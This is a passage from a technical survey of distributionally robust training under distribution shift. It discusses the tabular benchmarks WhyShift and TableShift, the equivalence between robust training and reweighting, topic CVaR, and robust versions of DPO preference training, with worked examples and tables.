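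A small share $\alpha$ needs a large sample, because the confidence interval is roughly as wide as one from a simple random sample of $\alpha N$ cases. With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 20% in the worst subsample, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points at a share of 0.39, 2.5 points at 0.1 and 8 points at 0.01. The problem is worse when the outcome is rare. In the sepsis study, a subsample of 10% contained only about 21 patients with sepsis, too few to measure how many of them the model missed. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports the same difficulty with small groups of patients and few events.

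The estimate can also be too low even when its interval is narrow. Suppose a rare group makes up 2% of patients, and the model is wrong for half of them and for 5% of everyone else. A heavily smoothed loss model may miss the rare group and select 2% of patients more or less at random. The reviewer would then report a worst-case error rate of about 6%, when the true worst case is 50%. The correction term cannot fix this, because it uses the true losses of the selected patients, few of whom are in the rare group.

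Selecting the wrong cases can only lower the expected estimate, as long as the selected share is right at each value of $Z$. The reviewer can therefore check the estimate by repeating the analysis with a more flexible loss model. If that model selects a subsample with clearly higher losses in data it wasn't fitted to, the original estimate was too low. Even if several models find nothing worse, they may all have missed a small group with high losses.

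## How the methods fare on tabular benchmarks and language models

Benchmarks with labelled data from many states, cities or years show how each method performs under real shifts, whereas worst-case tests cover shifts that may never happen. Large comparisons on census and traffic data have mostly been unfavourable to robust training. Researchers have proposed the same kinds of uncertainty set for language models, but there is less evidence on how well they work.

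### Which part moved in census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular data sets. Three come from the US census and record whether a person earns at least $50,000, has public health insurance, or has recently moved house. The other two record whether a traffic accident was severe and whether a taxi ride took more than 30 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained 22 methods on data from one place or year and tested them on others, using more than 86,000 combinations of method and settings.

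They then split the drop in accuracy of the best boosted-tree model into covariate and label parts, using the decomposition by Cai and colleagues. The table shows the seven pairs they studied most closely. The last column is the $R^2$ of a straight line that predicts accuracy at the new site from accuracy at the training site, across all methods and settings. A value near 1 means that the most accurate models at the training site are also the most accurate at the new site.

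| Outcome and shift | Drop in points | Share due to $Y$ given $X$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance in New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
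| Income in California, mostly young to mostly older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling, because they found few natural cases in which the covariates were the main cause. Accuracy on the source data predicted accuracy on the target data well in the two pairs with mostly covariate shift, but poorly in the other five.

The paper states in one place that conditional shift was the main cause of the drop in 80% of all 169 pairs, and in another that the figure was 87.2%. It also describes the 169 pairs both as all the pairs in the study and as only those that lost more than 8 points. The first description fits better, because the places and years listed for the natural shifts give exactly 169 pairs, and one of these, New York from 2010 to 2017, lost only 6.4 points. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but conditional shift was clearly common in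 these data.

This may be partly because the data sets leave out many causes of the outcome. The income data, for example, have only nine features. Liu and colleagues expect conditional shift to be rarer for images and text, where the input usually contains most of what an annotator needs to choose the label. Their data cover only economics and transport, so the percentages may not hold for hospitals.

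Earlier tabular benchmarks mostly tested covariate shift. Liu and colleagues show this with relative regret, the percentage by which a model's error on a new population exceeds that of the best model for that population. If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the best model 20%, the relative regret is 50%. Regret was small when they trained on the largest demographic group in five common data sets and tested on the smallest. One of the five was COMPAS, on which marginal DRO had beaten ERM. A method that assumes a fixed $P(Y \mid X)$ was therefore reasonably suited to that data set, but would have been less suited to the shift between California and Puerto Rico.

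*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), by contrast, reports a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift, across 15 tasks and 19 types of model. It also finds that changes in label frequencies mattered for the size of the drop in accuracy. The two benchmarks may disagree less than it seems. A correlation across several tasks can be high just because some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift, whereas the $R^2$ values above compare models on a single task. Label shift also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, so WhyShift's decomposition would count part of it as conditional shift.

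### Robust methods against ordinary training

WhyShift included five robust methods: CVaR, DRO with a chi-squared divergence, a version of each that is less sensitive to outliers, and group DRO, which minimises the worst average loss over recorded groups such as men and women. None limited the shift to the covariates or to the label given the covariates. The negative results therefore apply mainly to uncertainty sets over the joint distribution of covariates and label, and to groups that may have had little to do with the shift.

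These robust training methods were competitive with the others on the moving-house, taxi-ride and artificial age-shift pairs, but did worse on the remaining four. Conditional shift accounted for 82%, 100% and 0% of the performance drop on those three pairs, respectively, so the kind of shift doesn't explain where these methods were competitive. Results also varied widely with the settings.

Ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and boosted trees, were competitive on six of the seven pairs. They lost about as much accuracy as other models when the data shifted, so they did well at the new site mainly because they had started from a higher accuracy. Gardner likewise found in *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* that standard models with low error on the training distribution were the most robust under both kinds of shift studied.

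The comparison between trees and DRO was not quite fair, because all the DRO methods used neural networks. A tree ensemble might win because trees suit tabular data, whatever the training objective. Liu and colleagues' August 2025 version of the benchmark, expanded to eight data sets, 172 pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, supports this explanation. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and how its settings were chosen mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

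Namkoong's *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models in which the type of model had the largest effect on accuracy. The effect of the uncertainty set was inconsistent, and a set that helped predict insurance did not necessarily help predict income. Robust training was unreliable even when models were scored on accuracy in the state where they did worst, which is closer to what DRO is designed to protect.

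One reason is that the worst-case distribution did not resemble any real state. In one test, the researchers trained ordinary boosted trees on the distribution that KL-based DRO had identified as the worst case. Accuracy in the worst of 50 states rose, but overall accuracy in the new states fell a lot.

Namkoong also reports tests of structured sets. For covariate shift, the researchers trained on people under 25 and measured accuracy in the worst-performing age group, with groups from 20–24 to 75 and over. They let only the few covariates that differed most between age groups shift, and varied how many. For conditional shift, they trained on data from Nebraska and tested on data from Louisiana, using methods including that of Sahoo and colleagues. Income's relation to insurance changed more than any other covariate's. In both tests, performance varied a lot with the variables they selected.

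This supports the idea that it matters which part is assumed to shift, but it doesn't show that developers can make a good choice in advance. The researchers ranked the variables by comparing the training population with the test populations. A developer without data from the new site would have to rank them by judgement or from past shifts.

### A missing feature, a few labels or new weights

In the income example, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the shift before trying to repair it. Their procedure builds on the shared covariate distribution used in the decomposition:

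1. Weight both samples towards the covariates that the sites share.
2. Fit one model of the outcome to each weighted sample.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the absolute difference between the two models.
4. Read off the branches where the difference is large.

For California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. These jobs require a lot of communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the missing variable was command of English, which the census had recorded but the benchmark data did not include.

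Adding it cut the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 methods did better in Puerto Rico, but it gave no significant improvement in South Dakota. Recording a variable helps only if that variable causes the shift, as with the condition $C$ in the earlier example.

Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico. Adding cases from the region identified by the tree raised accuracy more than adding cases at random, for each of five ordinary types of model. But the procedure needs labelled cases from the new site to find that region, and they had 4,000 available, so the test doesn't show that 250 labels are enough.

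*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also relies on labels from the new site. It notes that robust methods have been ineffective on real tabular shifts, and represents the data with a language model's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode a text's meaning. A model trained on these embeddings can then adapt to the new labels. A language model prompted directly, without labelled examples, did poorly across sites with different amounts of conditional shift. It can adapt when the prompt includes examples, but the 20,000 labelled cases from the original site don't fit in the prompt.

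WhyShift tested several methods that rebalance the training data without information from the new site, either by giving each class or group equal weight or by discarding cases until the classes or groups are the same size. Combined with boosted trees, these methods performed about as well as boosted trees alone. Choosing their settings with data from the new site hardly changed this.

### When reweighting gives the same model as robust training

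Robust training and reweighting are closely related. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, show that a DRO solution can, under certain conditions, also come from ordinary training on a suitably weighted data set. They consider $K$ distributions, such as one per hospital, and write $C_k(\theta)$ for the average loss on distribution $k$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The robust problem is

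$$\min_\theta \ \max_k\ \{C_k(\theta) - r_k\},$$

where the calibration constants $r_k$ allow for some distributions being harder than others. Ordinary group DRO sets them all to zero.

If $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of this problem and the losses are differentiable, there are weights $\lambda_k \ge 0$ that sum to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_k \lambda_k \nabla C_k(\theta^*) = 0.$$

So $\theta^*$ is also a stationary point of ordinary training on a mixture with those weights. If no such weights existed, moving in some direction would lower every $C_k$, and therefore their maximum, so $\theta^*$ could not be a local minimum.

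For example, suppose a model must predict one number for everyone at two hospitals. The average outcome is 2 at hospital A, with a variance of 1, and 6 at hospital B, with a variance of 5. The expected squared errors are

$$C_A = (\theta-2)^2 + 1, \qquad C_B = (\theta-6)^2 + 5.$$

The worse of the two losses is lowest at $\theta = 4.5$, where both equal 7.25. Ordinary training (ERM) also predicts 4.5 if hospital B has 62.5% of the weight, but it predicts 2.8 if 80% of the training data come from hospital A and 20% from B.

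Hospital B gets more than half the weight only because its outcomes are noisier. Setting each $r_k$ to the lowest error that any model could achieve at that hospital, 1 for A and 5 for B, removes this effect. The hospitals then get equal weight, and the robust prediction is 4. Słowik and Bottou suggest this choice because it limits how much higher each group's error is than it would be with its own model.

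The result also covers infinitely many distributions, but under stronger conditions. Nearly all the probability of every distribution must lie within the same bounded region. The gradient of the loss must be bounded and continuous, and it must not change too abruptly with the parameters. Images satisfy the first condition because pixel values are bounded.

With a convex loss, every stationary point is a global minimum, so the equivalence is exact, but neural networks don't have convex losses. Słowik and Bottou give an example with two losses, $\tanh(1+\theta)$ and $\tanh(1-\theta)$, each with a small multiple of $\theta^2$ added. The larger of the two is lowest at $\theta=0$, but the equal mixture has a local maximum there, so ordinary training on that mixture would move away from the robust solution. They suspect this problem is rare in large networks but have no proof.

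Conversely, any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is a local minimum of the robust problem if each $r_k$ equals that model's own loss on distribution $k$. Someone who can choose the calibration constants $r_k$ freely can therefore justify almost any weighting as robust. Choosing these constants partly decides which groups matter most, but most users of DRO leave them at zero without discussing them.

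Robust training is still necessary because nobody knows the right weights beforehand. A typical algorithm finds them by repeatedly training on the current mixture and then raising the weights of groups with high losses. In an illustration with a linear classifier, ERM correctly classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority, while DRO, using an algorithm of this kind, correctly classified 83% and 82%.

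The equivalence helps explain the weak benchmark results. Robust training over a set of reweighted distributions can only change how much each training case counts. If the model is flexible enough to fit every training case, the loss is close to zero for every group, and no weighting makes much difference. The result then depends on regularisation, meaning the penalties or early stopping that prevent a perfect fit. Słowik and Bottou cite a 2021 study by Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing improved performance on the worst group as much as regularised group DRO did.

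### Topics as covariates

In language modelling, $X_1$ can be a document's topic. Suppose a model learns from a mixture of news and restaurant reviews, and people then use it only for reviews. If the reviews themselves stay the same, this is subset shift, because the topic is the only covariate that shifts.

Oren and co-authors introduced topic CVaR for this case in 2019. They average the loss within each topic and then take the CVaR over topics, as in marginal DRO. Joint DRO would take the CVaR over single sentences, so the worst case could consist of odd or garbled sentences that no model could predict. They also subtract a baseline loss for each topic, estimated with a simple model of word pairs, because some topics are harder to predict than others. This baseline serves the same purpose as the calibration constants of Słowik and Bottou.

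Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 40 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely words. When models were trained on a mixture of Yelp reviews and news and tested on reviews alone, topic CVaR reduced perplexity by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training.

Reviews were already in the training data and only their share changed in the test, which is the kind of shift topic CVaR is designed for. The result doesn't show how the method would do if the test contained a new topic, or if people started to write reviews differently.

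### Prompts, answers and preferences

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. They then tune the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

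Here the prompt $x$ and the two answers, $a$ and $b$, are the covariates, and the label is the answer that a person prefers. If the person prefers $a$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}\right].$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards $a$ and away from $b$, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If a share $q$ of people prefer $a$, the expected loss is

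$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-q)\,m,$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(m) = q$.

The prompts shift when people start using a coding assistant for medical questions, and the preferences shift if new annotators judge the same answers differently. Both often happen at once when a product reaches a new country.

The distribution of answers can also shift because of training. The comparisons usually contain answers from earlier models, whereas the finished model gives its own. An uncertainty set that fixes the distribution of prompts and answers doesn't cover this shift.

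### Robust versions of preference training

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to protect RLHF and DPO against a shift in the prompts. For DPO, it minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions within a total-variation distance $\rho$ of the training data. However, these are joint distributions over the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, so the set as written lets the preferences shift as well.

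If the worst case may use only comparisons from the training data, it takes a share $\rho$ of the probability from the comparisons with the lowest losses and puts it on the one with the highest loss:

$$(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(\ell) + \rho \max \ell.$$

With 1,000 comparisons and $\rho = 0.1$, the worst comparison counts 101 times as much as before. It may involve a hard prompt, but the annotator may also have clicked on the wrong answer.

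An uncertainty set that let only the prompt distribution shift would use the loss averaged over the answers and preferences at each prompt. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and the model has learned this correctly. A vote for $b$ then has a loss of 1.61, while the average loss for the pair is 0.50. Under the joint set, the worst case can put extra weight on the votes for $b$, which isn't possible when only the prompts shift. But most prompts come with one comparison, so the average is hard to estimate, as it is for marginal DRO with one label per patient.

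*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the distribution of prompts and answers fixed and lets only the preference between answers shift, so its uncertainty set is conditional. The method, DPO-PRO, assumes an estimate of the preference probability $q$ for each pair of answers and trains for the worst preference distribution near that estimate. The justification is that more data will reduce uncertainty about the prompts and answers but will not stop people from disagreeing about which answer is better.

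This argument is convincing for sampling error but weaker for deployment, because a developer who collects more coding questions still doesn't learn how the model will do on medical ones.

If such a set simply lets each $q$ rise or fall by at most $\delta$, and the result stays between 0 and 1, the worst case adds $\delta|m|$ to the loss, which penalises large margins. With $q = 0.8$, the best margin is 1.39 in ordinary training and 0.85 at $\delta = 0.1$. At $\delta = 0.3$ or more, it is zero, so the model learns nothing from that pair.

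The penalty is useful even when all the annotators agree. At $q = 1$, ordinary DPO has no best margin, because a larger one always lowers the loss. If $q$ is allowed to fall to 0.9, the best margin is 2.2. However, the penalty always moves the model towards indifference between the two answers. It does not let the model learn that one group of users prefers $a$ and another prefers $b$.

*Moving groups, prompts and preferences.* *TPO* (2026) lets three things shift: the mix of groups, the prompts within each group, and the preferences given a prompt and its answers. The sets are nested. The worst case first picks the worst preferences for each prompt and pair of answers, then the worst prompts within each group. In simplified notation, with $c$ for the preference, $\lambda_g$ for the weight of group $g$ and each maximum taken over an allowed set, the loss becomes

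$$\max_\lambda \sum_g \lambda_g\ \max_{Q_g(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a,b}\Big[\max_{Q_g(c \mid x,a,b)} \mathbb{E}_{c}[\ell]\Big].$$

This works because the sets are rectangular, meaning the choice of preferences for one prompt doesn't restrict the choice for any other. Like Factored DRO, it gives each part its own limit. Rectangular sets also allow preferences to become unfavourable for every prompt at once, which may be more extreme than any real change in users.

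To see how much each part can add, suppose 20% of prompts are contested, with 80% of people preferring the same answer, and the rest are clear, with 95% agreement. The model has learned these shares exactly. The share of contested prompts may double to 40%, and each preference share may fall by 10 percentage points.

| What may shift | Worst expected DPO loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.26 |
| Prompts | 0.32 |
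| Preferences | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.55 |

The 10-point change in preferences accounts for most of the increase, although it sounds milder than a doubling. The extra loss is about twice as large on a clear pair as on a contested one, because the model's margin is larger on the clear pair. A developer who uses the same $\delta$ for every pair therefore hedges most on the pairs with the strongest agreement. A limit on the relative change in each preference, like $\Gamma$, would allow a 5% minority to grow by fewer percentage points than a 20% minority.

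*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) discusses an earlier method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, which computes a separate DPO loss for each recorded group's comparisons and minimises the worst-case weighted sum of these losses. If the weights are unrestricted, the worst case puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Prompts and preferences may both differ between groups, but only in the combinations already in the data. Słowik and Bottou's result implies that a local minimum of this problem is also a stationary point of ordinary DPO with suitable group weights.

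*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* also identifies weaknesses in the evidence for these earlier methods. The group method was not tested on a shift in preferences. The theory for the total-variation method concerns whether the training algorithm converges, meaning that it solves its own worst-case problem, but this does not establish that new users get better answers. The paper's own analysis applies to any algorithm that solves its robust DPO problem, but it also does not show whether the chosen set resembles a real change in users.

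Separating the effects of changes in prompts and preferences would take three tests against ordinary DPO. The first would use new prompts judged by the same annotators, the second would use the same prompts and answers judged by new annotators, and the third would change both. An overall score on a new data set mixes these shifts, so it cannot show whether a method that protects only against changes in preferences did well because of that protection.

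### Why results differ between studies

How well DRO performs depends heavily on whether the shift in the test matches the set used in training. In their work on robust satisficing, Li and colleagues simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. Running out of product 2 costs more than running out of product 1, so DRO orders extra stock of product 2. They gave DRO the exact size of the shift and drew 500 random directions for it. Savings relative to ERM tended to grow with the shift, but not in every direction. When demand rose mainly for product 1, the extra stock of product 2 could make DRO worse than ERM, even with the correct radius.

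Studies that introduce a method often test it on a shift that fits the method's uncertainty set, as the topic CVaR paper did with reviews and news. WhyShift used naturally occurring shifts between states and cities, and most of the robust methods it tested had no information about the direction of those shifts. In the health-survey study, conditional DRO helped on a natural shift, but its hedge happened to move predictions in the same direction as the needed correction.

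The choice of settings matters just as much. In the main WhyShift comparison, Liu and colleagues kept the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training site. This rule works against robust training, which usually lowers accuracy there somewhat. For example, the rule would select the classifier that favours group a from the two described earlier, because its error on the training population is 2 points lower. But the other classifier is better if group b grows to 40% of the population.

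Liu and colleagues tested other rules for choosing settings on the move from California to Puerto Rico. Using data from California, choosing the settings with the smallest gap between groups, or the best accuracy in the worst group, made no significant difference. Choosing them with labelled data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles, so the robust models included good ones that could not be identified with data from California.

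A study that tunes on target data, unlike one that doesn't, measures how well a method can perform when labels from the new site are already available. Singh and colleagues, for example, tuned each method separately on each test population, and the causally restricted set did best in that setting. Labels from the new site could instead be used for training or for finding a missing feature, so a fair comparison gives every method the same labels.

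The labels used for tuning shouldn't also be used for the final score. With 250 labelled cases and a true accuracy of 72%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If 200 configurations were equally good and their errors independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 8 points above the true accuracy. Real configurations make many of the same mistakes, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

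Duan and colleagues define domain generalisation as allowing no data from the new site during training, not even unlabelled cases. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that the usual way of testing such methods may still leak information about the test data.

Without target data, the developer can at least choose validation data that differ from the training data in a realistic way. For data collected over time, Cai and Ye's *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* identifies the split between training and validation data as a key reason for poor results after a shift. With past data from several hospitals, the developer can hold out each hospital in turn and keep the settings that do best on the held-out hospitals.

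When only one source of data is available, *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts* proposes searching for a split whose two halves differ as much as possible in chosen summary statistics. A second version generates artificial data whose statistics match those expected at the new site. Both let a developer compare robust and ordinary models before any labels arrive, but a model chosen this way is protected only against differences that those statistics capture.
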